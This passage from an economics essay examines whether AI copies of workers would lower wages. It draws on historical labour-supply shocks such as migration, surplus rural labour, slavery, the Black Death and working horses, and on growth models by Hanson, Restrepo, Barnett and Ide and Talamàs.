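Trammell does not say how likely his case is. In the comments under his post, however, he told Barnett that he might be the more pessimistic of the two about wages, because capital could move in this way. Barnett had argued that AI could push wages below subsistence.

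Some signs suggest that AI is drawing investment away from other uses. The San Francisco Fed (2026) reports that information equipment, software and data centres made up a third of US business investment in the third quarter of 2025, the highest share since 1947. In February 2026, an analyst at Pantheon Macroeconomics found that corporate investment in equipment would have fallen without AI spending (Edwards, 2026, *Without AI spending, U.S. corporate investment in equipment would be negative*). But much of this information equipment and software helps people work, and firms may have cut other investment for reasons unrelated to AI.

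Goldman Sachs estimates reported by Axios are more direct. Data centre projects earn builders more than twice the gross margin of non-tech projects, so they draw construction workers and machinery away from other buildings. Firms that pay for AI tokens may also cut back on other software. But higher borrowing costs had reduced other investment by perhaps $10 billion, less than 2 per cent of companies' AI spending.

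## What happened when labour supply jumped: migration, surplus rural labour and slavery

Models of copied labour disagree about wages mainly because they assume different things about how quickly capital follows new workers and how closely those workers resemble existing ones. Employers have had sudden access to more labour before. Some could hire from a countryside with far more people than its farms needed, others saw migrants arrive within months, and slaveholders bought people outright. Each of these cases resembles copying in some way, but none matches it closely.

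### Wages while the countryside has workers to spare

*Economic Development with Unlimited Supplies of Labour*, by Arthur Lewis (1954), describes countries such as Egypt, India and Jamaica, where so many people shared the land that some could leave without reducing the harvest. A family member might add almost nothing to the crop but still ate a share of it, and nobody would leave for a factory job that paid less than that share. The factory wage therefore depended on the average output of the family farm. In practice factories usually had to pay at least 30 per cent more than farm earnings. Lewis thought this was partly because towns were expensive and partly because people disliked the regimented life.

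Suppose a share of the farm is worth $1,000 a year, so the factory pays $1,300. Each factory worker produces $2,000, which leaves a profit of $700. The equipment for one more job costs $3,500, so the profit from a thousand workers is enough to create 200 more jobs a year. If the owners keep reinvesting everything, they employ more than 10,000 people after thirteen years, and the wage is still $1,300. If there were 9,000 farmers at the start and births have replaced those who left, profits have grown from about 6 per cent of national income to about 25 per cent. Lewis used this mechanism to explain how a country's saving rises from 4 or 5 per cent of its income to 12 to 15 per cent, since most saving comes out of profits.

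Better machines don't raise the workers' pay either. If output per worker rises to $2,600, profit nearly doubles and the wage stays the same. Sometimes the customers gain instead. When Lewis wrote, sugar output per acre had roughly trebled in 75 years, but sugar workers still went barefoot and lived in shacks. Low productivity in tropical food farming kept their pay down, and buyers abroad got cheaper sugar.

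Wages stay flat until investment has caught up with the number of spare workers and factories have to bid against each other for people, which economists call the Lewis turning point. They can rise earlier, for instance if food becomes more expensive or farmers get better seed. If the farm share rises to $1,400 and factories still have to pay 30 per cent more, the wage goes to $1,820 and the profit on each worker drops from $700 to $180. Employers therefore have an interest in keeping farmers poor. In Japan, farm productivity doubled between 1880 and 1910, but higher rents and taxes took much of the gain away from farmers, which also held down wages in industry.

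Copies resemble Lewis's spare workers in that their price depends on the cost of adding one more, not on how much each produces. But in his model investment uses up the spare workers, whereas investment in compute makes more copies, so an economy of copies has no such turning point, although it could still run short of something else. Lewis's villagers could also eat from the family's harvest if they did not get a factory job, while a contract reviewer who loses her job to a copy usually has no family farm to rely on.

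### When wages began to rise in China

China has been the largest test of the model. After 1978, its factories drew workers from the countryside for decades, and economists still argue about whether and when the supply of spare workers ran out. Estimates of how many were left differ several-fold, so Zhang, Yang and Wang (2010), in *China Has Reached the Lewis Turning Point*, looked at wages instead. They surveyed 88 villages in three poor counties of Gansu province, reasoning that the last spare workers would live far from where new jobs were.

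After inflation, a day of harvest work in these villages paid 17.0 yuan in 1993 and 17.2 yuan in 2003, with a dip in between. By 2006 it paid 26.8 yuan, a rise of about 16 per cent a year. Pay in the slack months rose by almost half over the same three years, which suggests that the labour shortage was not just seasonal. Meanwhile, the share of villagers who worked outside their home county rose from 28 to 40 per cent. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the era of surplus labour was over.

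In the cities, the change seems to have come earlier. Hongbin Li and colleagues (2012), in *The End of Cheap Chinese Labor*, report that average urban pay, in 2010 dollars, was $1,004 a year in 1978 and $1,026 in 1997, then grew by 13.8 per cent a year until 2010. Much of the apparent stagnation before 1997, which resembles the flat wages in Lewis's model, comes from converting yuan into dollars at an exchange rate that was overvalued until 1994. Measured in yuan, real urban wages grew by 5.9 per cent a year over that period, nearly tripling. As the model predicts, they still lagged behind output, which grew by 9.9 per cent a year.

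Spare workers were only one reason for low pay. For much of this period, the state assigned people to enterprises and set their wages largely by seniority. Pay rose rapidly in the years when the government privatised many of those enterprises and the one-child policy was slowing workforce growth.

Athukorala and Wei (2015) surveyed the debate, found the evidence mixed and urged more attention to the institutions that keep people from moving. *The puzzle of migrant labour shortage and rural labour surplus in China* concludes that cities can run short of migrants while villages still have workers to spare. The surveys that Zhang and colleagues used suggest how this can happen. In 2007, more than 55 per cent of people aged 15 to 24 were migrant workers, but only about 3 per cent of women over 45 worked outside their home county, because migration rules made it hard for a family to settle where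 one member had a job. Copies have no families to leave behind, and a supplier can put them to work for any customer with an internet connection, so a surplus in one place would not last long alongside a shortage in another.

### The Mariel boatlift

Lewis thought that the effect of migration on wages depended heavily on its size. He wrote that the arrival of a hundred thousand Puerto Ricans a year had a negligible effect on wages in the United States, but that free immigration from India and China would pull American wages down until they exceeded Asian wages only by the cost of moving and the usual gap. The migrations that economists have studied most closely are much closer to the Puerto Rican case.

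On 20 April 1980, Fidel Castro announced that Cubans could leave for the United States from the port of Mariel. About 125,000 went, most by early June, and well over half settled in Miami. Migrants often choose cities where pay is already high or rising, which can hide any fall in wages they cause. Castro's decision had nothing to do with wages in Miami, so the boatlift is unusually close to an experiment.

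The Mariel boatlift raised Miami's labour force by 7 per cent. In *The Impact of the Mariel Boatlift on the Miami Labor Market*, Card (1990) compared Miami with Atlanta, Houston, Los Angeles and Tampa–St Petersburg, and found virtually no effect on the wages or unemployment of less-skilled workers. He found little effect even on Cubans who had immigrated earlier, who presumably competed most directly with the newcomers. He suggested that Miami was able to absorb the newcomers because it had adjusted to other waves of immigrants over the previous two decades.

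Borjas (2017), in *The Wage Impact of the Marielitos*, followed the weekly pay of a narrower group, non-Hispanic men aged 25 to 59 without a high-school diploma. About 60 per cent of the arrivals had not finished high school, so the boatlift added 8.4 per cent to Miami's workforce but 18.4 per cent to the number of workers without a diploma. Before 1980, the men he followed earned about 10 per cent less in Miami than elsewhere. By 1985, they earned about a third less, and the gap did not return to normal until 1990. He estimates that the boatlift lowered their pay by 10 to 30 per cent. Men with a high-school diploma had no unusual fall in pay.

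Card and Borjas disagree partly about which cities to compare with Miami. Card chose his four partly because their employment had grown like Miami's up to 1984. Borjas objects that if the boatlift hurt Miami, this method selects cities that something else had hurt. Employment in Card's cities had grown less than half as fast as in Miami in the years just before the boatlift. The pay of Miami's men without diplomas fell by 22 per cent relative to those cities between 1979 and 1985, and by 35 per cent relative to four cities where employment had grown about as fast as in Miami before 1980.

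The rest of the dispute is about the samples, which are tiny. The survey behind Borjas's main result reached about twenty of these men in Miami in a typical year of the 1980s. Peri and Yasenov (2015) used a broader sample and concluded that Card had been right. Borjas replied that they had included teenagers still at school and Hispanic immigrants who arrived after 1980. Clemens and Hunt (2019) pointed out that the share of black men in Miami's low-skilled sample rose substantially over the same period. Black men earned less, so the average could fall even if nobody took a pay cut. For example, if black workers earn $6 an hour and others earn $9, a rise in the black share from a half to three-quarters lowers the average from $7.50 to $6.75.

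Card's finding and Borjas's can both be roughly right, since a large fall in wages for a small group hardly changes a city's average. In the earlier example where labour receives two-thirds of output, 8.4 per cent more workers with no new equipment would lower the average wage by less than 3 per cent, which a comparison of five cities could easily miss. It is still in doubt whether wages fell sharply for men without diplomas, and further analysis of the same data will not settle it, because the sample includes only twenty such men a year.

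*How Did the Miami Labor Market Absorb the Mariel Immigrants?* (2004) finds that after the boatlift, people in Miami used computers at work less than people in the same kinds of jobs in similar cities. This suggests that employers adapted by choosing methods that gave unskilled people more to do, which would have supported their wages. Firms that hire copies will probably adapt too, but they may reorganise work around what copies do well, which could leave less for people to do.

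The migrants who added about 55,000 workers to Miami's labour force were also customers. They had to rent homes, buy groceries and get their hair cut, often paying the same people they competed with for jobs. Running a copy creates demand only for chips and electricity, and whoever receives the $5 an hour paid for its work may live far from the reviewers it replaced.

### Soviet migrants in Israel

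Israel took in relatively more people, over a longer period. Arrivals from the former Soviet Union raised its population by 12 per cent in the first half of the 1990s (Friedberg, 1997, *The Impact of Mass Migration on the Israeli Labor Market*). Friedberg compared occupations instead of cities, and found that Israelis' wages grew substantially less in the occupations that employed more immigrants. Immigrants may have pushed pay down, or they may only have been able to get into occupations where pay was already doing badly.

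To separate the two explanations, Friedberg used immigrants' former occupations in the published version of her study (2001) to predict where they would add to the supply of labour. A Soviet engineer had chosen engineering long before he could know or care what Israeli engineers earned. With this method, she found no adverse effect on Israeli workers. But if the engineer ends up sweeping streets, he competes with street sweepers, and his Soviet occupation is a poor guide to whose pay he might affect.

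Capital had time to adjust. Eckstein and Weiss (2001), in *The Integration of Immigrants from the Former Soviet Union in the Israeli Labor Market*, counted immigrants by how much they could produce, which was at first less than their qualifications suggested but rose as they adapted to the country. On that measure, capital per worker stayed almost constant, which is enough to keep the average wage unchanged under constant returns to scale.

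Neither kind of delay applies to copies. A copy works as well on its first day as it ever will. A population that grows by 12 per cent over about five years adds little more than 2 per cent a year, whereas the capacity of AI chips has been growing 3.3-fold a year. If copies that could do most jobs multiplied at anything like that rate, the supply of offices, vehicles and machinery would be unlikely to keep up. Epoch AI thinks the hardware could soon run tens to hundreds of millions of agents. That would far exceed Miami's 55,000 new workers, even if each agent replaced only a fraction of a person.

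### When the workers left

Labour supply fell on American farms when the government ended the Bracero programme in 1964. The programme had let Mexican men work on the farms under temporary contracts since 1942, and almost half a million Mexican workers lost access to the jobs. The government ended it partly in the hope that growers would have to hire more Americans and pay them better. Michael Clemens, Ethan Lewis and Hannah Postel (2018), in *Immigration Restrictions as Active Labor Market Policy*, compared states where these workers had done much of the seasonal farm work with states that had employed few or none, to see whether farm wages rose more where more workers were lost. They found no measurable effect on the wages or employment of American farm workers.

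Growers had other ways to cope. Engineers had already developed a tomato harvester, and within a few years it picked nearly all of California's canning tomatoes. For some crops that no machine could pick, growers produced less. The harvester limited what a grower would pay a tomato picker, just as a copy limits what an employer would pay a contract reviewer, so removing the picker's competitors could not raise her wage above that limit.

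A law that limited copies could fail in the same way if employers had another cheap substitute, such as workers abroad or ordinary software. But a copy is more like the harvester than like the Mexican workers. If the government had banned the harvester too, growers would have had to pay higher wages or grow fewer tomatoes.

### What the price of an enslaved person measured

Unlike migrants, enslaved people did not keep their wages. In the 1830s, Frederick Douglass, who later escaped and became a leading abolitionist, worked as a caulker in Baltimore's shipyards. In his *Narrative* (1845), he recalls earning up to $1.50 a day and handing as much as $9 a week to his master, Hugh Auld, who sometimes gave him six cents back. Later, Auld let him find his own work if he paid Auld $3 a week. Douglass then had to buy his own board, clothes and tools, which cost about another $3 a week. If his upkeep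 had cost Auld the same amount, Auld had been left with about $6 of every $9 after paying for it.

A buyer would pay in advance for years of such income. Alfred Conrad and John Meyer (1958), in *The Economics of Slavery in the Ante Bellum South*, analysed the purchase of an enslaved person as an investment. If output and upkeep stay the same each year, then

price = (yearly output − yearly upkeep) × [1 − (1 + r)^(−T)] ÷ r

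where r is the interest rate and T is the number of years the owner expects the person to work. Suppose the work brings in $150 a year after the cost of land and tools, upkeep is $30, the interest rate is 8 per cent and T is 25. The price is then about $1,280. If dearer cotton raises output to $180, the price goes to about $1,600. Someone who buys at $1,600 earns 8 per cent, as before. The gain goes to whoever owned the person when cotton prices rose, and the enslaved person still receives $30 worth of food, clothing and shelter.

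This surplus could last because slaveholders could not expand the workforce as fast as demand for cotton grew. The United States banned the import of enslaved people in 1808, and a child took many years to reach full working age. The prices of enslaved people more than doubled between the mid-1840s and 1860. Competing suppliers can add copies of a trained worker far faster, and once a copy's work sells for only the cost of its upkeep, the first bracket in the formula is zero.

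### Free land and forced labour

Slaveholders took people by force because free workers would have cost more. The economist Evsey Domar linked this to the supply of land in *The Causes of Slavery or Serfdom* (1970). A family that can grow 100 bushels on free land will not work for a landowner for less than 100, so the landowner is left with nothing. If he can stop the family from leaving and feed it on 40 bushels, he keeps 60. Domar concluded that free land, free peasants and landowners who do not work cannot all exist together. In Russia, conquest opened up vast territory in the sixteenth and seventeenth centuries, and the state gradually took away the peasants' right to move.

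Where land is scarce, landowners do not need force, because people without land compete for work and push wages down. Domar admitted that his argument did not fit every case. The Black Death made labour scarce in fourteenth-century England, yet serfdom declined there, so a shortage of workers may give landowners a motive for bondage without giving them the power to impose it. Lewis saw both in colonial Africa. He wrote that every imperial power there had impoverished subsistence farming by taking land, demanding forced labour or imposing taxes that drove people to work for employers.

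Copies would make labour abundant, which by Domar's reasoning would weaken the motive to hold people in bondage. If an employer can buy a contract review from a copy for $5, and feeding and housing a person while she does it costs $8, her work is worth less than her upkeep and the employer gains nothing by forcing her to do it.

### Free workers beside enslaved ones

The effect of slavery on the wages of free workers is harder to establish. Free workers feared competition. Douglass describes white carpenters at a Baltimore shipyard who stopped work and demanded that the owner dismiss his black carpenters, who were free men. The white carpenters said that black carpenters would soon take over the trade. Racial hostility could explain the walkout just as well as a real threat to pay could.

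Enslaved people, who were about a third of the population of the slave states in 1860, also bought little of what free workers produced, because most had almost no money. However, southern pay did not obviously rise when slavery ended. The economic historian Robert Margo found that southern wages fell relative to northern ones after the Civil War. This doesn't isolate the effect of ending slavery, because the war and the decline of the plantations changed too much else at the same time.

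Caplan notes that owners could charge about a free labourer's daily wage for hiring out an enslaved worker. A slaveholder with a cotton plantation had little reason to rent someone out for less than that person's work growing cotton would bring in, and this kept up the price that free workers had to compete with. More profitable uses for chips can keep up the price of copied work in the same way.

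## How scarce land, energy and equipment can push wages below human subsistence

Under constant returns, wages can hold up because the stock of equipment eventually grows to match the number of copied workers. The supply of land does not grow with them, so each additional worker, human or machine, adds less output than the one before. If the number of machine workers keeps rising, a person's wage can fall below the cost of her food.

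### Hanson's growth model

In a model from 2001, Hanson describes an economy where wages rise for a long time and then collapse. Its output is

Y = A × L^α × K^β × M^γ

where A is the general level of technology, L is labour, M is ordinary computers and K is all other capital, including education and training. The exponents add up to less than 1, so doubling labour, computers and other capital less than doubles output. Hanson assumes this mainly to keep growth steady and doesn't say which input runs short, but a fixed amount of land would have the same effect.

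Labour is H + U, the work of humans plus the work of machines intelligent enough to replace them. A machine worker consists of computer hardware, which costs P and gets cheaper every year. Whoever buys one has to earn the interest on the purchase price and make up for the value the hardware loses, so

yearly cost of a machine worker = P × (interest rate + rate at which P falls)

Hanson assumes that the price of hardware, P, halves every two years, a continuous rate of about 35 per cent a year. At 5 per cent interest, hardware that costs $200,000 has to earn about $80,000 a year to cover interest and its loss in value. If a person does the same work for $40,000, nobody builds machine workers, and human wages rise along with output per person. Two years later, the hardware costs $100,000 and has to earn only $40,000 a year, while the human wage has grown to about $42,000, so building machine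 workers has become profitable.

Investors keep adding copies until the wage equals a copy's yearly cost, and from then on the wage falls as fast as the price of computing. A wage that starts at $40,000 a year drops in less than three years below $16,000, which is what a person needs if her upkeep costs $8 for each of 2,000 working hours. Interest rates would probably jump as growth took off, which would postpone the fall by about two years under the preferences Hanson gives as an example.

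For the growth rate, he sets α at 0.25, β at 0.5 and γ at 0.02. The human population grows by 1.5 per cent a year and general technology by 1 per cent. Before machine workers arrive,

growth = (1% + 0.25 × 1.5% + 0.02 × 34.7%) ÷ (1 − 0.5 − 0.02) = 4.3%

Afterwards, investors can buy labour at the price of computers, so the exponent on labour moves from the human population to the computers:

growth = (1% + 0.27 × 34.7%) ÷ (1 − 0.5 − 0.27) = 45%

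The economy used to double every sixteen years and now doubles every eighteen months. After ten years at the new rate, output is about 90 times as large. But the number of workers, nearly all of them machines, is about 2,900 times as large, and the wage has fallen to one thirty-second of what it was.

Wages can recover if customers insist on some services from real people, perhaps for status. Forethought's essay *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* calls such goods "human-intrinsic". If demand for them keeps labour's exponent at 0.05, Hanson finds that output doubles every 27 months and human wages grow by about 30 per cent a year. But if the exponent dropped from 0.25 to 0.05 overnight, wages would first fall by 80 per cent and take more than five years to recover.

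How fast wages fall depends heavily on how fast hardware gets cheaper. *Discussion*, Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian's (2025) response to Restrepo's paper, shows that the yearly fall in the price of microprocessors of a given quality slowed from 48 per cent in 1994–2004 to 8 per cent in 2008–2013. At 8 per cent, Hanson's formula gives growth of about 14 per cent after machine workers arrive, and the wage takes more than eight years to halve. AI hardware has improved faster, becoming about 45 times as efficient between 2014 and 2023, a slightly higher rate than Hanson assumed. Better algorithms had the same effect on language models as a further 22,000-fold increase in computing.

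### Why the wage levels off in Restrepo's model

In Restrepo's model, the nurse whose hour of bedside care takes 10 units of compute to replicate keeps earning $30 an hour as compute grows, because each unit still adds $3 of output. With constant returns and no scarce inputs except compute and human skill, more compute only lets the economy do the same things on a larger scale.

In Hanson's economy, each additional machine worker adds less than the one before. If the price of hardware stayed the same, owners would eventually stop building these workers and the wage would level off. But hardware keeps getting cheaper, which makes it worth building machines that add even less, so the wage keeps falling.

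Restrepo takes the amount of compute as given and does not model what it costs to supply. Suppose the cost of supplying a unit falls from $2 to $1. In Hanson's model, owners would add compute until each unit earned $1. In Restrepo's, owners could triple the supply and each unit would still earn $3, so cheaper hardware would make them richer without lowering the nurse's pay.

Thompson and colleagues question both of Restrepo's assumptions. Rare earth minerals could limit growth no matter how capable AI becomes, so his results hold only if AI can also replace materials, space and energy. They also want future models to calculate how much compute anyone would pay to produce.

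Cheaper robots can also lower wages permanently when land is not scarce, as in Trammell's economy of robots and equipment. In one version of the model in *Should We Fear the Robot Revolution?* (Berg, Buffie and Zanna, 2018), robots are perfect substitutes for people, returns are constant, and investors can add both robots and ordinary equipment. When robots become about two-thirds more productive, the wage settles 13.4 per cent lower, while the income of capital owners grows without limit. That is the effect of a single improvement. If robots kept improving for ever, as hardware does in Hanson's model, the wage would keep falling even under constant returns.

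| Model | Returns to scale | What changes | Wage in the long run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hanson | Diminishing | Hardware gets cheaper for ever | Halves every two years |
| Berg and colleagues, perfect substitutes | Constant | Robots improve, then stop improving | Settles 13.4 per cent lower |
| Restrepo | Constant | The quantity of compute grows for ever | Settles at a constant |

### Barnett's argument

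In a January 2025 essay, Barnett defines AGI as technology that can replace people in every kind of work, including jobs that don't exist yet. Each AGI worker therefore adds to the supply of labour just as another person would.

In the short run, his argument depends on AGI workers multiplying faster than the equipment they use. The world's computing capacity routinely doubles within a few years, while doubling the American railway network would require extensive planning and slow permitting. In three scenarios simulated by Berg and colleagues, better robots lower the wage by 9 to 11 per cent if the stock of ordinary equipment stays fixed, even though the robots are imperfect substitutes for people. If investors can add equipment, the wage eventually rises by 8 to 24 per cent.

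More equipment does not help people if AI outbids them for it. *Wages under superintelligence* argues that being outbid could leave people with only what they can earn with their bare hands.

Barnett calls his short-run argument "potentially misleading" because AGI would also build equipment and invent better technology. He thinks wages could rise for many years after AGI arrives. But in the long run he expects land and energy to limit production, since investment cannot create more of them. If land has an exponent of c in the production function, multiplying both workers and equipment by n multiplies the wage by n^(−c). If c is 0.05, a thousandfold increase in both lowers the wage by 29 per cent.

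Better technology can make up for this, so the argument holds only if innovation also slows. While technology is still far from its physical limits, more AGI researchers mean more inventions, and wages may rise. Near those limits, additional workers mostly make land scarcer. Barnett points out that productivity growth of 1 per cent a year for 30,000 years would multiply productivity by about 10^129, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. This is a convincing reason to think that growth must end, but it gives very little indication of when, since the same growth rate multiplies productivity by only 2.7 over a century.

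Barnett's last premise is that an AI worker will eventually need less upkeep than a person. In an economy of human workers, pay cannot stay below subsistence, because people starve and the shortage of labour pushes wages back up. AGI workers would remove that floor by continuing to work for pay that no person could live on. Even if an AI used as much energy as a person, it could get more done, because it would not get tired or lose concentration. A commenter on *What about the horses*, an essay that replies to Barnett, says people have a biological minimum wage of 100 watts, and asks what happens when better workers run on 10 watts.

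Scarce land can also make food more expensive. Suppose an acre can either feed one person or hold the solar panels for fifty copies. Each copy earns $500 a year and needs $300 for chips and maintenance, which leaves $200 for land. The owner of the copies can therefore offer $10,000 a year for the acre. A person who does the same work also earns $500 a year, but her food now costs at least $10,000 a year.

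Barnett guesses that wages have roughly a 1 in 3 chance of falling below subsistence within 20 years and a 2 in 3 chance within 100. He based these numbers on judgement rather than a model, and he allowed for laws that protect human workers, customers who prefer people, and reluctance to trust AI with management. Even then, he thinks people may live comfortably on investments, welfare payments and charity.

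### How scarce is land?

Trammell thinks scarce resources have only a weak effect on wages because their share of income is so small. Even if that share were 5 per cent, workers and equipment would have to increase a millionfold to halve the wage. Hanson's exponents imply a 23 per cent share for fixed inputs, which looks far too high for the present economy.

In Hanson's model, however, the wage would still fall if fixed inputs had a lower share. When he raises each exponent by a fifth, which leaves about 8 per cent for fixed inputs, the economy doubles in less than six months and the wage falls with the price of hardware. Investors build many more machines before scarcity makes the next one unprofitable.

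Today's share may also be a poor guide to an economy with far more workers. The exponents in these models keep land's share constant however scarce it becomes. Suppose instead that other inputs are harder to use in place of land:

1 ÷ output = 0.95 ÷ (workers and equipment) + 0.05 ÷ land

All quantities start at 1, and landowners again receive 5 per cent of income. After a thousandfold increase in workers and equipment, output is only about 20 times as large, landowners receive 98 per cent of it, and the wage has fallen by more than 99.9 per cent. If landowners' share had stayed at 5 per cent, the wage would have fallen by 29 per cent. No one has data on increases this large.

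Restrepo expects AI to help expand the supply of land and energy. General technical progress could also offset the scarcity, but it might have to be fast. If workers and equipment both grew 3.3-fold a year, as the capacity of AI chips has, and inputs in fixed supply earned 5 per cent of income, productivity would need to grow by about 6 per cent a year to keep the wage steady. With Hanson's share of 23 per cent, the required growth would be about 32 per cent a year.

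*What about the horses* questions whether AI will be a perfect substitute for people. An AI might do the work of 1,000 programmers but only two economists. People could then specialise in economics and would produce more as AI workers multiplied, though the essay admits that the price of their output might fall faster than the output grows. In Restrepo's model, the cost of compute caps wages even when AI is better at some tasks than others, and that cap falls if scarce land lowers the value of compute.

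### English wages and the Black Death

Before industrialisation, England had a fixed amount of land, but its population changed greatly. *When Did Growth Begin?* (Bouscasse, Nakamura and Steinsson, 2021) compares the population with the real wages of unskilled building workers. Between 1300 and 1450, plagues, including the Black Death of 1348, halved the population, and wages rose substantially. The population then recovered and wages fell. By 1630, both were almost exactly where they had been in 1300.

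The simplest version of their model has

wage = (1 − α) × A × (land ÷ workers)^α

If α were 0.5, halving the number of workers would raise the wage by 41 per cent, and restoring the original number would undo the gain. Bouscasse and colleagues estimate that productivity, A, did not grow before 1600, so technical progress did not offset the effect of more workers on wages.

Productivity then grew by about 2 per cent a decade until 1800, and by 5 per cent a decade between 1810 and 1860. Steam power also made land less important, because producing energy took less of it. After 1760, land rents rose only modestly while labour and capital grew very rapidly. This is probably the best historical evidence against Barnett, since technology reduced the economy's dependence on its scarcest input. Wages still stagnated in the late eighteenth century, which Bouscasse and colleagues attribute to rapid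 population growth rather than to owners of capital taking most of the gains.

Such slow progress could raise wages because the human population grew only slowly in response to higher incomes. Bouscasse and colleagues estimate that a doubling of real incomes added only 3 to 6 percentage points per decade to population growth, so the population took more than a century to recover half of its losses from a plague. Copies could multiply much faster, and progress of 5 per cent a decade would be far too slow to keep up.

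Pre-industrial people could also limit their numbers before they reached bare subsistence. The historian Gregory Clark argues that living standards stayed above that level for 100,000 years. *A Review of Gregory Clark's A Farewell to Alms* calls this a "preventive check equilibrium", in which people marry later or have fewer children. Owners of copies have no similar reason to limit the number they run. A competing owner will run another copy as long as it earns more than it costs.

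### Working horses

A century after Ricardo described a farmer dismissing men so that he could feed horses, farmers were getting rid of their horses. The number of working horses in England peaked at 3.25 million in 1901, according to a passage by Clark quoted in The Geography of Transport Systems' *Horse-Drawn Carriage, Dublin c1900*. By then, trains had replaced horses for long-distance haulage and steam engines had replaced them for driving machinery, but horses still ploughed fields, pulled carriages and worked in mines. The internal combustion engine then took over much of that work, and by 1924 fewer than two million horses were left. In the United States, the horse population fell by 85 per cent between 1910 and 1960, according to *Learning (more) from horse employment history*.

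Clark points out that there was always a wage at which working horses could have kept their jobs, but it would not have paid for their feed. If a horse eats $2 of oats a day and an engine does the same work for $1, the owner loses money by keeping the horse, even if he can find plenty for it to do.

When cheaper goods leave customers with more to spend on other things, the new demand helps displaced workers only if they can provide what customers want at a price that covers the workers' upkeep. Equitable Growth's *Technological Progress Anxiety* notes that the argument that new spending will create enough work would also have predicted, wrongly, that horses would have enough work to pay for their oats.

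*What about the horses* argues that people are better placed than horses were because they can use new technology, such as by driving a tractor. People who get richer from automation may also spend their money on things that other people make. Commenters object that horses had advantages over engines too, since they could find their own food and reproduce. Engines displaced them anyway, partly because factories could make engines in large numbers. The tractor argument is persuasive as long as AI needs people to direct it, but AGI in Barnett's sense could also drive the tractor.

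Unlike horses, whose owners decided how many to keep, people can own land, chips and shares, and they can vote for taxes and payments that support those who own none of these. *On comparative advantage and AGI* suggests that societies may need some way other than wages to give people a good living. But Thompson and colleagues warn that the owners of AI companies could become so powerful politically that workers would no longer receive even the value of what they add. If those owners dominated a democracy, voting might not be enough to secure the payments. Property would help those who had it. A worker who earns $500 a year can't pay $10,000 for a year's food, but she can grow it herself if she owns the acre it requires.

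## Whether compute, tasks or people are the scarce input

A law firm charges $200 for a contract review that takes a lawyer two hours, so her time brings in $100 an hour. Then copies learn to do the review for $10, but a lawyer still has to spend ten minutes checking and signing each one. If clients have plenty of contracts at $200, she can sign six an hour, which bring in $1,140 after paying for the copies, and firms will bid up her pay. If clients have only a few contracts, most lawyers have nothing to sign, so they undercut each other and the money goes to whoever has the clients. If the law lets a copy check and sign as well, nobody will pay her more than the copy costs. The copies cost the same to do the review in all three cases, but they lower her pay only when lawyers' time isn't scarce.

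### Workers, solvers and copies

Ide and Talamàs (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Knowledge Economy*, model an economy where people's time and knowledge are the only inputs until AI arrives. Each person has time to attempt, say, one task a day. A finished task is worth 1 and an unfinished one is worth nothing. Some people can finish hardly any tasks and others nearly all, but nobody knows who can finish a given task until someone tries it. Firms therefore let less knowledgeable people (workers) try first and pass whatever defeats them to more knowledgeable people (solvers). If each question takes up a fraction h of a solver's day, and each worker finishes a share z of tasks without help, then

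workers per solver = 1 ÷ [h × (1 − z)]

When h is one half, one solver can help four workers who each finish half of their tasks on their own, or twenty who each finish 90 per cent.

Each unit of compute then runs one copy, which can also attempt one task a day. Every firm uses the best model available, so all copies can finish the same share of tasks, say 85 per cent. There are more copies than people could supervise or consult, so some copies have to work alone. There are also more tasks than people and copies together can attempt.

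A copy that works alone produces 0.85 a day on average. If it rented for 0.80, firms would make 0.05 on each copy and bid for more. If it rented for 0.90, nobody would run one alone, and the owners of the unused compute would cut their price. So the rental rate settles at 0.85.

A person who can finish every task can supervise 13.3 of these copies. Together they finish 13.3 tasks a day. The compute costs 11.3, and competition among firms raises her wage to the remaining 2. The table applies the model's wage formulas to her and three other people, in an economy where h is one half and people's knowledge is spread evenly from nothing to everything.

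| Share of tasks the person can finish | Wage before AI | Copies finish 42.5%; they work and advise | Copies finish 85%; they work and advise | Copies finish 85%; they only advise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.36 | 0.27 | 0.43 | 0.85 |
| 50% | 0.62 | 0.50 | 0.64 | 0.85 |
| 85% | 1.00 | 1.48 | 0.85 | 0.91 |
| 100% | 1.58 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 1.24 |

Copies that can finish 42.5 per cent of tasks compete with workers for routine jobs. The best human advisers switch to supervising copies, which leaves the remaining workers with worse advisers. Only people who can finish more than about 61 per cent of tasks gain. (A 2024 draft by Ide and Talamàs gives a cutoff of 48 per cent, but by the model's formulas a person who can finish half of all tasks loses.) Copies that can finish 85 per cent of tasks are also good, cheap advisers, so the least knowledgeable people gain too. People who can finish between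 about 63 and 95 per cent lose, and many of them used to answer the questions that copies now answer.

If copies can only give advice, whether for technical or legal reasons, the spare ones have nothing to do, so the rental rate drops to zero. Someone who can finish no tasks alone can then finish 85 per cent of them with free help, and she keeps everything she produces. The most knowledgeable person's wage falls from 1.58 to 1.24, because copies compete with her as an adviser and can't do routine work for her. Markus' Academy's *Introducing AI Agents*, a summary of a talk by Talamàs, explains that advice helps most the people who get stuck most often. Output is lower than when copies can also do tasks themselves, and the owners of compute bear that loss.

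Total wages rise in either case. When copies can work alone, a unit of compute earns 0.85 whether or not its copies work with people, so anything a mixed team adds goes to the people in it.

Ide and Talamàs think their distinction explains why studies of AI at work seem to disagree. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that an AI assistant in a call centre helped the less skilled staff most. Berger and colleagues found that after ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, firms advertised fewer entry-level office jobs and more executive ones, as if AI were already doing basic work. Many other things also affected hiring in those years, so this match with the model is only suggestive.

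Better copies can make people's time more valuable while taking over some of their work. *The Turing Valley* (Ide and Talamàs, 2024) shows this for copies that know more than people about some things and less about others. Suppose copies finish 60 of every 100 tasks and pass the other 40 to people, who can finish only ten of them. If each task takes a person a day to try, a day of human work finishes 0.25 tasks on average. If the copies improve and pass on only ten tasks, of which people can finish five, that average rises to 0.5. People finish half as many tasks, but a day of their time is worth twice as much because they waste less of it on tasks that nobody can finish. This result holds only if people cannot build on a copy's unfinished attempt. If they could, they would already have been finishing the tasks that the better copies take over, and the improvement would lower their pay.

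### When tasks run short

In Ide and Talamàs's model, everyone who knows less than a copy becomes unemployed if compute outgrows the supply of tasks. *The Economics of Superabundant AI* (Garicano, 2025) builds on this result and describes three regimes. The prices below are for copies that can finish 60 per cent of tasks.

| Regime | Rental rate of compute | Price of a task | Wages |
|---|---|---|---|
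| More tasks than compute can handle | 0.6 | 0 | Everyone has work, and people earn more the more compute they save or make productive |
| More compute than tasks, and copies can work alone | 0 | 0.6 | People who know less than a copy lose their jobs, and the rest handle what copies can't |
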